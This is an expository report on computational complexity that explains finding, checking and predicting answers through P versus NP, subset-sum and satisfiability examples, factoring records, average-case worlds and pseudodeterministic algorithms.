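# Finding, checking and predicting answers in computational complexity

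## What finding, checking and predicting mean

Computational complexity theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve a problem. Much of the field grew around the observation that, for many problems, people can check a proposed answer quickly but know no quick way to find one. For example, checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, while filling in the grid may take an hour. Nobody has proved that this gap is real for computers in general. Whether it is real is known as the P versus NP question, and there is a million-dollar prize for answering it.

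The gap also raises the question of whether someone who can recognise a correct answer knows enough to predict it, or at least some of its properties. That depends on what "checking", "finding" and "predicting" mean, and each term has a fairly exact meaning.

### A small example

Take the list 3, 34, 4, 12, 5, 2. Which of these numbers add up to 9?

Without a better method, a person can try every subset. Each number is either in or out, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 subsets, counting the empty one. Checking one subset is much less work. Checking {4, 5} means confirming that both numbers are on the list, adding them, and comparing the total with 9. Exactly two of the 64 subsets add up to 9, {4, 5} and {3, 4, 2}.

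A list this short is easy to search, especially since 34 and 12 are too big to use, which leaves only 16 subsets. Adding a number to the list doubles the number of subsets but lengthens the check by at most one addition. A list of 60 numbers has more than $10^{18}$ subsets, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 36 years. A list of 300 numbers has more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe, a comparison from Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science*. Checking one of those subsets still takes no more than 299 additions.

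### Polynomial time

Complexity theorists define "quick" by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. Stephen Cook (2022) gives the standard definition in *The P versus NP Problem*, the official statement of the prize question. A procedure runs in polynomial time if there is a fixed number $k$ such that, on every input of length $n$, it stops within $n^k + k$ steps. Adding a column of numbers meets this condition, but trying all $2^n$ subsets of a list does not, because $2^n$ eventually exceeds every fixed power of $n$.

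"Length" here means the number of symbols it takes to write the input down. One way to solve the example without trying subsets is to keep a table of the totals from 0 to 9 and mark which ones are reachable as you consider each number on the list. That takes a few dozen steps. A target of a hundred digits fits on two lines of paper, but its table would need at least $10^{99}$ entries. The table method is fast only when the numbers are small, so it does not run in polynomial time.

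Treating polynomial time as a stand-in for "feasible" has obvious weak spots. Cook concedes that a program needing $n^{100}$ steps could never run even on an input of length 10. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, makes the same complaint from the other side, since a procedure taking $1.00000001^n$ steps is exponential and would in practice beat one taking $n^{10000}$. His defence is partly empirical: the polynomial procedures that people actually find for real problems have mostly turned out to be usable, and the exponential ones mostly not. The definition is also stable. Moving from one ordinary model of a computer to another generally costs no more than a squaring or cubing of the running time, which leaves a polynomial a polynomial. (Quantum computers may be an exception.)

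### Decision problems, search problems and NP

The example contains two tasks. "Does any subset add up to 9?" is a decision problem, whose answer is yes or no. "Give me a subset that adds up to 9" is a search problem, whose answer must be a subset. P is the class of decision problems that can be solved in polynomial time.

NP is the class of decision problems whose "yes" answers come with short, quickly checkable evidence. The formal version uses a verifier $V$, a polynomial-time procedure that reads a problem $x$ together with a proposed answer $w$ and either accepts or rejects. The proposed answer goes by the name of certificate, or witness. A decision problem is in NP when it has such a verifier and a fixed number $k$ for which

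$$x \text{ is a "yes" case} \iff \text{there is some } w \text{ with } |w| \le |x|^k \text{ such that } V(x, w) \text{ accepts.}$$

The bars stand for length. In the example, $x$ is the list together with the target 9, $w$ is a subset, and $V$ adds up the numbers in the subset. Without the limit on the length of $w$, a certificate could be a full transcript of the exhaustive search, and a verifier whose allowed time grows with the length of what it reads would have enough time to check it.

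The definition guarantees evidence only for "yes" answers. If the target is changed to 13, no subset works, and in this case a short argument shows it. With 12 included, the other numbers would have to add up to 1, which is impossible. Without 12, the usable numbers 3, 4, 5 and 2 total 14, so one would have to leave out a 1, which isn't on the list. Nobody knows how to give a similarly short argument for every list and every unreachable target.

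NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial". The name comes from an older definition based on imaginary machines that may have several possible moves at each step. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a verifier can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself, much as the natural way to check that 27 × 89 = 2,403 is to do the multiplication. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would mean that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most complexity theorists believe that the answer is no.

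P and NP contain only decision problems, but for many problems, a fast way to answer the yes-or-no question also gives a fast way to find a solution. Suppose a machine could instantly answer yes-or-no questions about subset sums, and we want a subset of 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2 that adds up to 9. We can go through the list and ask, for each number, whether the other remaining numbers can still make 9 without it. They can without 3, so we cross it out, and then we cross out 34 for the same reason. Without 4, the remaining 12, 5 and 2 cannot make 9, so we keep 4. Continuing in this way, we cross out 12, keep 5 and cross out 2, which leaves {4, 5}. This takes six questions, whereas a full search would check 64 subsets. Cook describes the same method for logical formulas, settling one variable at a time, and notes that if P = NP, the search problem behind every NP problem can also be solved in polynomial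 time.

For some problems, a fast way to decide whether an answer exists is known, but a fast way to find one still is not. For example, a polynomial-time test can determine whether a number is composite, meaning that it has a divisor other than 1 and itself. The test can show that a 600-digit number has such a divisor without identifying one. Finding one is the problem of factoring, for which no polynomial-time procedure on an ordinary computer is known.

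### Where the question came from

The logician Kurt Gödel came close to stating the P versus NP problem fifteen years before it entered computer science, in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann dated 20 March 1956. Logicians had known since the 1930s that no machine can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Gödel (1956) considered proofs of limited length. A machine can determine whether a formula $F$ has a proof of $n$ symbols by trying every string of that length. Gödel asked how fast $\varphi(n)$ grows, where $\varphi(n)$ is the number of steps that the best possible machine needs for the worst formula.

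Gödel wrote that if the number of steps a machine needs to search for a proof of length $n$ grew only like $k \cdot n$, or even $k \cdot n^2$, machines could completely replace the mathematician's thinking on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. A mathematician could set $n$ so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. Gödel considered such slow growth entirely possible. The number $N$ of candidate strings grows exponentially with $n$, so this machine would cut the work from $N$ steps to about $\log N$ or $(\log N)^2$, and he knew of problems in number theory where a clever method saves that much. He wondered whether testing a number for primality was another, and the test for compositeness later confirmed that it was. Whether proofs can be found this quickly is still open. Aaronson points out that replacing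 Gödel's $k \cdot n^2$ with any fixed power of $n$ turns his question into exactly P versus NP.

The letter lay among von Neumann's papers, and Gödel's editors learned of it only in 1988. Lance Fortnow says in a survey for Communications of the ACM that it is unclear whether von Neumann ever read it. The subject would not have been new to him, since he had raised questions in 1949 about how much work a known decision procedure for algebra and geometry would take, according to Urquhart's *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* (2010).

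So the field began without Gödel's letter. Cook presented *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* at a conference in Ohio in May 1971. He showed how to translate any problem in NP into a question about tautologies, which are formulas of propositional logic that are true whatever truth values their variables take. The translation describes a machine's run, step by step, in one long formula. A fast test for tautologies would therefore yield a fast procedure for every problem in NP. Cook conjectured that no such test exists and thought it "worth spending considerable effort" to prove this. A year later Richard Karp showed that a fast procedure for any one of 20 other familiar problems would also yield fast procedures for all of NP, and he introduced the notation P and NP.

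A problem in NP is called NP-complete if every other NP problem can be translated into it in this way. One example is deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. A polynomial-time procedure that solved this problem for every list and every target would prove that P = NP.

Leonid Levin reached similar results independently in the Soviet Union. His research dates from 1971, and he published it in a two-page paper, *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973). Cook wrote about recognising which formulas belong to a set, whereas Levin wrote directly about search. Levin started from the observation that a problem may have an algorithm and still be impractical to solve, because the algorithm requires a "fantastically large amount of work" (in English translation).

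### Recognising, producing and predicting

P versus NP compares the ability to recognise an answer with the ability to produce one. A person or machine can recognise an answer if it can tell whether a given candidate is right, and can produce one if it can find a right answer unaided.

If an object passes a check, then it has the property that the check tests for. When $V$ accepts {4, 5}, it is certain that 4 and 5 are on the list and add up to 9, whether the subset came from a long search or a lucky guess. But recognizing an object we already have doesn't let us predict which object a procedure will find. In the crossing-out procedure above, starting with 3 led to {4, 5}, while starting with 5 would have led to {3, 4, 2} with the same verifier.

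Predicting is a separate ability from finding and checking. In this report, to predict an answer means to state it, or further properties of it, with better than chance accuracy, before having the answer and with less work than finding it would take. Without the limit on work, running the whole search and then announcing the result would count as prediction.

An answer can be unknown, and so open to prediction, even when the problem already determines it. The list and the target fix every subset that works, whereas tomorrow's weather depends on facts that nobody has yet gathered. Oded Goldreich writes in XRDS's *Invitation to Complexity Theory* (2012) that the problem contains all the information needed, and that solving it means making an implicit answer explicit. Aaronson opens his essay with a remark by Alan Turing against the assumption that a mind that has a fact has all its consequences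 at the same moment. Complexity theory even uses the difficulty of prediction to define randomness. In Goldreich's account, a coin toss counts as random if predicting it is infeasible, even in a universe where physics determines every toss.

The definition of predicting covers both naming the answer ("it will be {4, 5}") and stating further facts about an answer without naming it. In the small example, several such facts take very little work to find. No answer contains 34 or 12, because both exceed 9. Every answer contains exactly one of 3 and 5, because 9 is odd and those are the only odd numbers on the list. The check uses neither fact, since it only adds and compares, but both hold for any subset that passes. Every answer also contains 4, but the easiest way to see that is to try 3 and then 5 and work out what else each one needs, which already finds both answers. The problem does not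 determine whether the answer will have two members or three, since one subset of each size passes.

Wherever a quick check exists, naming the answer cannot be much easier than finding it. Suppose someone has a fast way of guessing that hits a right answer one time in a hundred, with each guess independent of the last. Checking the guesses as they come will turn up a right answer after about a hundred attempts on average, so the guessing method was already a method of search. If finding is hard, then any fast guesser must fail almost always. (It may still beat chance, but with $2^{300}$ subsets to pick from, doubling the odds of a blind guess is no use to anyone.)

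Stating further facts is less tightly linked to finding. Someone who could reliably answer every question of the form "is the target still reachable without this number?" could find the whole answer by going through the list once, so knowing all such facts amounts to finding, but knowing only a few may not. For example, the parity argument about 3 and 5 also works on a list of 300 numbers. It quickly shows that any subset with an odd total contains an odd number of odd members, but it leaves nearly all of the search still to do.

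## Why finding seems harder than checking

Exhaustive search, such as trying every subset of a list, works for any problem whose answers can be checked quickly, but it takes up to $2^n$ checks when an answer consists of a yes-or-no choice for each of $n$ items. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, because $2^{10}$ is about a thousand. With a procedure that takes $n^2$ steps, the same speedup would allow an input about 32 times as long.

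A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be quick to solve. *The Status of the P Versus NP Problem* (Fortnow, 2009) gives the example of dividing 40 students into compatible pairs. There are more than 300 billion trillion possible pairings, but a method Jack Edmonds published in 1965 solves the problem in polynomial time. No such method is known for dividing students into compatible groups of three. *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP* (Wigderson, 2009) gives a similar example. Finding a short route between two cities is easy even on a map of a million cities, but no fast general method is known if the route must also pass through every other city exactly once. The belief that finding is harder than checking therefore comes from many failed attempts to find fast methods for particular problems.

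### A measured gap

We can put numbers on the gap for factoring. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of challenge numbers, each the product of two secret primes. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) factored the 250-digit number RSA-250. *Integer Factoring Records*, a list kept at the French computing laboratory LORIA, dates the result to 28 February 2020. According to the team's announcement, also hosted by LORIA, the work took roughly 2,700 core-years, meaning that a single processor core would have needed about 2,700 years. In practice it took tens of thousands of machines a few months, according to the press release *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020).

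Checking the answer takes one multiplication of two 125-digit numbers. The method taught in school requires 15,625 single-digit products and some addition, which a computer finishes in far less than a thousandth of a second.

The team used the number field sieve, since trying divisors one at a time would have taken more than $10^{120}$ divisions. The sieve looks for two square numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by the number to be factored. For 21, the squares 25 and 4 both leave a remainder of 4. Their difference is $5^2 - 2^2 = (5-2)(5+2) = 3 \times 7$, which gives the factors. For a 250-digit number, nearly all the work goes into collecting enough partial matches to assemble such a pair.

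Two larger numbers were factored in September 2026. On 3 September, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit divisor of RSA-260 and joked that he had used pencil and paper. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* pointed out that anyone could confirm the divisor with a single division. The division did not reveal the method, and the magazine guessed that Lu had been testing primes one by one. His own account, published six days later and summarised in Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, described running the number field sieve on graphics processors (GPUs), which took about 4,900 GPU-days and cost about $414,000. The same month, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reported factoring RSA-896, which has 896 binary digits, or 270 decimal ones. That took ten days and about 30 GPU-years,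 according to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?*, and Weis did not claim to have sped up the algorithm significantly.

Keys in current use have at least 2,048 binary digits. John D. Cook, in *New RSA number factored* (2026), estimates that breaking one would take roughly ten billion times the effort of factoring RSA-260. That estimate assumes the best publicly known method, and nobody has proved that no better one exists. In November 2026 rumours spread that an AI company had found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* reports that Aaronson repeated the rumour on his blog and then struck the comment out, and that no such algorithm had appeared by early December. A company with a practical algorithm could prove it simply by publishing the factors of a 2,048-bit challenge number.

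### NP-complete problems

Factoring is probably not NP-complete, so a fast factoring method would break a lot of encryption and leave most hard problems in NP as they were. A fast method for an NP-complete problem would carry over to all of them, and a small translation shows how. Take the formula

$$(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) \text{ and } (\text{not } x_1 \text{ or } x_3) \text{ and } (\text{not } x_2 \text{ or not } x_3).$$

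Each variable is true or false, and the formula holds if every bracket contains at least one true entry. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a formula hold, and it is NP-complete.

Imagine a party with one guest for each of the six entries. Two guests are friends if their entries come from different brackets and do not contradict each other, as "$x_1$" and "not $x_1$" would. The problem is to find three guests who are all friends with one another. Any such trio has one entry from each bracket, and all three entries can be true together, so making them true satisfies the formula. There are two such trios, matching the formula's two solutions. One consists of $x_1$, $x_3$ and not $x_2$, and the other of $x_2$, not $x_1$ and not $x_3$.

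The same recipe turns a formula with 500 brackets into a party at which one looks for 500 mutual friends, and writing out the guest list is quick. A fast way of finding large groups of mutual friends would therefore be a fast way of satisfying formulas, and by Cook's theorem a fast way of solving everything in NP. (Formulas with only two entries per bracket, like this one, happen to be easy. Three per bracket are enough to make the problem NP-complete.)

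If such an algorithm existed and were fast in practice, it could produce optimal transport schedules and much better weather forecasts, according to Fortnow. Machine learning could be done by finding the smallest program that fits the data. Gödel's proof-finding machine could find a proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length, say under 100 pages, so whoever proved P = NP might also be able to solve the other Clay prize problems. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets over an open line, would be impossible.

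Wigderson argues that NP covers most of what people seriously try to find out, since scientists and engineers rarely take on a question unless they expect to recognise a good answer. That seems right for mathematics, where a proof either follows the rules or doesn't. He admits he is speculating about the arts. The theory would apply to novels only if there were an explicit program for verifying that a novel is good.

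### From yes-or-no answers to a solution

The crossing-out procedure for subset sums has a counterpart for formulas. If a machine can decide whether any given formula can be satisfied, four questions to it are enough to find satisfying values for the three variables above.

1. Can the formula be satisfied at all? Yes.
2. Can it be satisfied with $x_1$ true? Yes, so we make $x_1$ true. The first bracket is now settled, and the second requires $x_3$ to be true.
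3. Can it be satisfied with $x_1$ and $x_2$ both true? No, because the third bracket would then require $x_3$ to be false. We make $x_2$ false.
4. Can it be satisfied with $x_1$ true, $x_2$ false and $x_3$ true? Yes, and the search is over.

Fixing a variable leaves a shorter formula, so the machine can already answer each question. A formula with $n$ variables needs $n + 1$ questions, so 300 variables need 301 questions instead of $2^{300}$ trials. The same method works for the other NP-complete problems, because they translate to satisfiability and back.

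Answering the second question, "is there a solution with $x_1$ true?", requires a prediction. As with subset sums, reliable answers to all such questions would yield a solution, so for these problems, reliably making such predictions is as hard as finding a solution. If P ≠ NP, no fast procedure can make these predictions reliably.

A predictor that sometimes makes mistakes can still be good enough if its errors are independent. Suppose it is right 99% of the time. On a satisfiable formula with 300 variables, it would get all 301 answers right about one time in twenty. Checking the final result exposes the failures, so about twenty attempts would usually be enough. If the predictor were right only 90% of the time, the chance would fall to about one in 60 trillion. Asking each question several times and taking the majority answer would fix this, provided that the errors change from one asking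 to the next. Repetition doesn't help if the predictor always makes the same mistakes, because it might be right about most formulas and still fail on the ones that the procedure needs.

The link also depends on which yes-or-no question the predictor can answer. The test for compositeness reveals no divisor, but answers to "does this number have a divisor between 2 and $k$?" would be enough to find one. Choosing $k$ to halve the remaining range each time would find the smaller factor of RSA-250 in about 415 questions.

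Mihir Bellare and Shafi Goldwasser showed in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (1994) that, under an assumption similar to P ≠ NP but for much longer running times, knowing which inputs have solutions is not enough to find a solution quickly for some problems in NP. The assumption is that some problems with certificates checkable in doubly exponential time (roughly $2^{2^n}$ steps) cannot be solved in doubly exponential time. From such a problem one can build an NP problem with so few meaningful inputs that all its yes-or-no answers for inputs up to length $N$ fit into about $\log N$ bits. There are only polynomially many ways to fill in those bits. If the answers were enough to find a solution quickly, a searcher without them could try every way of filling in the bits, run the search with each, and use the verifier to check each result. The problem would then be in P, which contradicts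 the assumption. Bellare and Goldwasser built the problem for this proof, and it is not one that people need to solve in practice.

### Levin's universal search

A verifier is also enough to build a search procedure that is, in one sense, as fast as any possible. The procedure, which Levin described in his 1973 paper, runs every possible program side by side, giving a program of $\ell$ bits about $1/2^{\ell}$ of the total running time. The verifier checks each output, and the procedure stops at the first one that passes.

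If some program of $\ell$ bits finds a solution in $t$ steps, universal search finds one in about $2^{\ell} \cdot t$ steps, plus the time for checking. The factor $2^{\ell}$ stays the same as the inputs grow, so it doesn't affect whether the running time is polynomial. So if P = NP, universal search is already a polynomial-time method for finding solutions, although nobody could tell from its code that it runs in polynomial time.

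The factor makes the procedure impractical. For a program of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, it is $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$. It is so large because the procedure, which needs no insight into the problem, in effect runs every wrong program of the same length alongside the right one. The procedure also never stops when there is no solution, unless someone adds a time limit.

### Worst cases and typical cases

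NP-completeness concerns the hardest inputs of each size, so a problem can be NP-complete even if most of the inputs that people care about are easy. The travelling salesman problem asks for a shortest tour through a set of cities. Fortnow reported that people were solving instances with more than 10,000 cities, and that the best programs for satisfiability could often settle formulas with a million variables. Mathematicians have since found a walking tour of 49,687 British pubs and proved that no shorter one exists. In the same year as Fortnow's report, Wigderson wrote that no computer would solve the travelling salesman problem for even a 100-city map. That may be true of the methods we have, if it means that they can't solve every possible 100-city map.

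Cryptography needs the opposite situation, in which typical inputs are hard, because a code that is unbreakable for only one key in a billion is useless. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity Theory* (1995), Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, and illustrated them with a schoolteacher who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss with a problem the boy cannot solve.

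- In Algorithmica, P = NP or something close to it is true. Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the teacher can check.
- In Heuristica, hard problems exist but are rare. The teacher would need about as long to find one as Gauss would need to solve it.
- In Pessiland, hard problems are easy to come by, but not together with their answers. The teacher can stump Gauss and then cannot show the class the solution.
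- In Minicrypt, the teacher can start from an answer and build a hard problem around it, which is what a one-way function allows. Public-key cryptography is still impossible.
- In Cryptomania, public-key cryptography works as well.

Most researchers believe that we live in Cryptomania. Someone who multiplies two large primes seems to create a hard problem, factoring the product, whose answer they already know. The RSA system relies on this. But a proof that P ≠ NP would leave at least four of the worlds possible, and it would not show that factoring is hard.

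### Why there is no proof

In 1975 Michael Sipser, then a graduate student, bet Leonard Adleman an ounce of gold that someone would settle P versus NP by the end of the century. He paid up in 2000, as Scientific American's *Searching for Easy Answers to Hard Computational Questions* recounts. (Adleman had meanwhile become the A in RSA.)

One early idea was diagonalisation, which Turing used to show that some problems have no algorithm. It means constructing a problem that every fast procedure gets wrong on at least one input. Such arguments usually still work if every machine involved can consult the same extra source of answers, called an oracle. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. An argument that works with every oracle therefore cannot settle whether P equals NP.

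In the 1980s, circuits looked like a more promising way to prove P ≠ NP. A circuit is a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and P ≠ NP would follow if some NP-complete problem needed circuits whose size grows faster than every fixed power of the input length. Alexander Razborov proved this in 1985 for the problem of finding large groups of mutual friends, but only for circuits without NOT gates. He and Steven Rudich later gave a reason the method had stalled. Proofs of this type use a property that most functions have, that no function with a small circuit has, and that can be tested quickly given a full table of the function's values. Such a test would also distinguish truly random functions from the imitations that cryptographers build with small circuits, and cryptographers believe that no quick test can do that. If they are right, finding is hard in a stronger sense than P ≠ NP requires,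 and that hardness rules out proofs of this type.

Most experts are nevertheless confident that P ≠ NP. William Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled his colleagues three times, and the share who believed this rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Among the 2019 respondents whom he counted as having thought hard about the problem, it was 99%. The respondents were volunteers, and their main evidence is that every attempt to find a fast method for any of the thousands of NP-complete problems has failed, when a single success would have proved that P = NP. Individual problems sometimes turn out to be easier than they looked. Primality testing had been known to be in NP since the mid-1970s before three computer scientists in Kanpur showed in 2002 that it is in P, according to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science*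 (2021). But a fast method for primality testing, unlike one for an NP-complete problem, did not provide fast methods for the other problems in NP, and a fast primality test that used randomness had existed since the 1970s.

A related question may have been settled since the last poll. The determinant of a two-by-two table of numbers is $ad - bc$, and changing the minus to a plus gives the permanent, $ad + bc$. For a 13-by-13 table, both expressions have more than six billion terms. The determinant has a well-known shortcut, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none, at least for circuits that only add and multiply. This conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. On 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of it, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. An AI model wrote Anthropic's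 proof and a proof-checking program accepted it, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that no human mathematician has checked it, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

Even if the proofs are correct, P versus NP stays open. Ruling out circuits that only add and multiply does not rule out ordinary programs, which can also inspect the individual digits of their input and branch on them. Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof that P ≠ NP might not be far off. Varun Kanade of Oxford, quoted in РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, thought that such a proof would probably take new approaches.

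### What quantum computers change

In the mid-1990s Peter Shor found a polynomial-time method for factoring on a quantum computer. It uses a repeating pattern of remainders. For example, dividing the powers of 2 by 21 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, and then the same six again. So $2^6$, which is $8^2$, and $1^2$ are again two squares with the same remainder. Their difference is $(8-1)(8+1) = 7 \times 9$, where 7 shares the factor 7 with 21 and 9 shares the factor 3. For a 600-digit number the pattern is far too long to follow step by step, but a quantum computer could find its length quickly. Existing machines are far from being able to do this, and John D. Cook remarks that they cannot yet factor even 21 without cheating.

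For problems without such a pattern, quantum computers offer much less. Lov Grover's search method, also from the 1990s, finds a passing candidate among $N$ in about $\sqrt{N}$ steps. For subsets of a list of 60 numbers, that cuts the work from about $10^{18}$ steps to about a billion, but for 300 numbers it would still take about $10^{45}$ steps. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in the same decade that no quantum method that only tests candidates can do substantially better. A faster method would have to exploit some structure in NP-complete problems, as Shor's method exploits the repeating remainders, and nobody has found a structure that makes this possible.

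## When many answers pass the check

Even when answers are easy to find, a check may not be enough to predict which one will be found, because many different answers can pass. Suppose a computer needs a 1,000-digit prime. It can pick 1,000-digit numbers at random and test each one. About one in 2,300 is prime, so a few thousand tests will usually find one. But there are more than $10^{996}$ such primes, and knowing the test isn't enough to predict which one the computer will find.

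### Counting what stays open

This kind of uncertainty is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If $N$ answers pass the check and a solver is equally likely to return any of them, $\log_2 N$ bits of uncertainty remain. With two passing answers, as for the subsets that add up to 9, one bit remains and a guess is right half the time. With $2^{20}$ passing answers, 20 bits remain and a guess is right about once in a million tries. Someone with the full list would need twenty questions, each halving the list, to identify the answer the solver returned.

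The check does remove some uncertainty. A formula with 300 variables has $2^{300}$ possible assignments of true and false, so an arbitrary assignment carries 300 bits. If $2^{20}$ assignments satisfy the formula, learning that one has passed cuts the uncertainty from 300 bits to 20. Learning that a 1,000-digit number is prime removes only 11 of its roughly 3,322 bits.

Even so, some properties of the answer may be easy to predict. Every 1,000-digit prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. If three quarters of a formula's solutions make $x_1$ true, "true" is a good guess for $x_1$, however many solutions there are.

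### The solver's habits

The count of open bits assumes that the solver is equally likely to return each valid answer. A solver that returned {4, 5} nine times in ten would leave about half a bit open instead of one. A solver that always returns the smallest answer, in some fixed order, leaves nothing open for anyone who knows this rule and can find the smallest answer, but finding it takes much the same work as the solver does.

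Recognising the smallest answer can also be harder than recognising an answer. To confirm that an assignment is the first one that satisfies a formula, a verifier must rule out all the earlier ones, and *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) points out that nobody knows how to do that in polynomial time. Some other rule for singling out one solution might be easier to check, but the paper cites a result that makes this unlikely. If every satisfiable formula had one designated solution, and a verifier could confirm in polynomial time that a solution was the designated one, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a sequence of larger and larger classes of problems built on top of NP, and most complexity theorists expect it to keep growing forever.

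### Random methods with repeatable answers

A program that makes no random choices returns the same answer every time, but for some problems the only known fast methods are random. Gat and Goldwasser (2011), in *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications*, studied algorithms that make random choices and still return the same correct answer on almost every run. They called these Bellagio algorithms, but the usual name is now pseudodeterministic. Huynh and Nordström introduced the same idea independently in 2012, according to *Pseudodeterministic Communication Complexity* (2025). One use is in cryptography, where people in different places may need to generate the same public number without relying on one of them to choose it.

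Random choices can lead to a fixed answer. Suppose we want to find a point where the polynomial $xy - x$ is not zero. We can settle $x$ first. With $x = 0$, the polynomial is zero whatever $y$ is, so we reject 0. With $x = 1$, it becomes $y - 1$, which is not always zero, so we keep 1. Then $y = 0$ gives $-1$, so the answer is $(1, 0)$.

Working out by algebra whether a large polynomial is zero everywhere may be impractical, but a random test is fast. We substitute random numbers from a large range, and a polynomial that is not zero everywhere will rarely come out as zero. Two runs use different random numbers, but each question has only one right answer, so both runs end at the same point unless a test errs. Gat and Goldwasser proved more generally that a search problem has a pseudodeterministic algorithm exactly when a procedure without randomness can solve it using the answers to yes-or-no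 questions that a fast random method answers reliably.

Finding the same answer on every run can take much more work than finding any answer. If at least half of $N$ closed boxes contain a 1, opening boxes at random finds a 1 in at most two tries on average. Goldwasser, Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that any method that nearly always picks the same box must open on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ boxes for some arrangements. For a million boxes, $\sqrt{N}$ is a thousand.

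Getting a repeatable answer can require reading even more of the input when answers are hard to check. *Pseudo-Deterministic Quantum Algorithms* (Hugo Aaronson, Gur and Li, 2026) describes a puzzle whose input hides one short string of bits. Any other string of the same length is a correct answer, so if the string has 20 bits, a blind guess fails about once in a million tries. But a method that always gives the same answer must make sure its answer isn't the hidden string. Each hidden bit depends on every entry in a long block of the input, and even a quantum computer must read a fixed fraction of the whole input to avoid the string consistently. If a random method can find an answer with few reads of the input, and checking an answer also takes few reads, a quantum computer can always get a repeatable answer with at most about $\sqrt{N}$ times their combined number of reads.

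### The same prime every time

Gat and Goldwasser's main open question was whether a polynomial-time pseudodeterministic algorithm can produce primes. *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms and the Structure of Probabilistic Time* (2021) makes explicit that a full answer would need to cover primes of every length. In 2009 the mathematician Terence Tao asked for a method that uses no randomness, and nobody has found one, according to Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Big Prime Number* (2023).

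Lijie Chen, Zhenjian Lu, Igor Oliveira, Hanlin Ren and Rahul Santhanam came close in 2023. Their *Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes* gives a random polynomial-time algorithm that, for infinitely many lengths $n$, returns one particular $n$-bit prime with high probability. For the other lengths, it may fail. The same method works for any property that is common enough among strings of each length and that a program can test in polynomial time.

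The proof uses a chain of lengths, each a fixed power of the one before. It starts at the shortest length with a slow, repeatable method that goes through all the numbers in order and takes the first prime. An earlier construction by Chen and Roei Tell turns this computation into a list of candidates for the next length. There are then two possibilities.

- The list contains a prime. The first prime on the list is then a repeatable choice for the longer length, and finding it is less slow, relative to that length, than the original search was.
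- The list contains no prime. Random numbers of that length are prime fairly often, so the primality test can tell the list from random numbers. The construction turns any test with this ability into a shortcut for the slow computation, which gives a fast, repeatable method for the shorter length.

Unless the shortcut works at some earlier length, repeating the argument along the chain eventually produces a list that is quick enough to search directly, so the algorithm succeeds for at least one length in the chain. Starting new chains from longer and longer numbers gives infinitely many successful lengths, but the proof does not identify them in advance. A December 2025 revision of the paper made only minor fixes, so the restriction to infinitely many lengths remains. *Pseudo-Deterministic Construction of Irreducible Polynomials over Finite Fields* (Rai, 2024) gives a polynomial-time pseudodeterministic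 method without this restriction for polynomials that cannot be factored, the algebraic counterpart of primes.

The choice of prime also depends on the primality test's code. Oliveira and colleagues note that replacing the test with another correct one, or just rewriting its code, might change the prime. Predicting the output therefore requires knowing more about the solver than which numbers its test accepts.

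### Answers that must exist

For some search problems, a theorem guarantees that every input has an answer. Complexity theorists call these total search problems, and the class of those with quickly checkable answers is TFNP. Factoring belongs to it, because every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation. Another example is to take a list of ten different two-digit numbers and find two different groups of them with the same total. The list has 1,023 non-empty groups and no total can exceed 945, so at least two groups must share a total, but this counting argument does not identify them.

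Nash equilibria are a well-known example from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. When two cars meet on a narrow road, "both keep left" and "both keep right" are both equilibria, so a complete description of the game does not determine which one the drivers will reach. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, playing each move with equal probability. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

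His proof does not include a fast way to find one. An essay in Inference illustrates the difficulty with a house in which every room has exactly two doors. Someone who enters from outside and always leaves a room by its other door can never enter the same room twice, so they must eventually come out through a second outside door. But they may have to walk through every room to reach it, and the number of rooms can be exponential in the length of the house's description. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium for three players is as hard as any problem of this kind. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng extended the result to two players.

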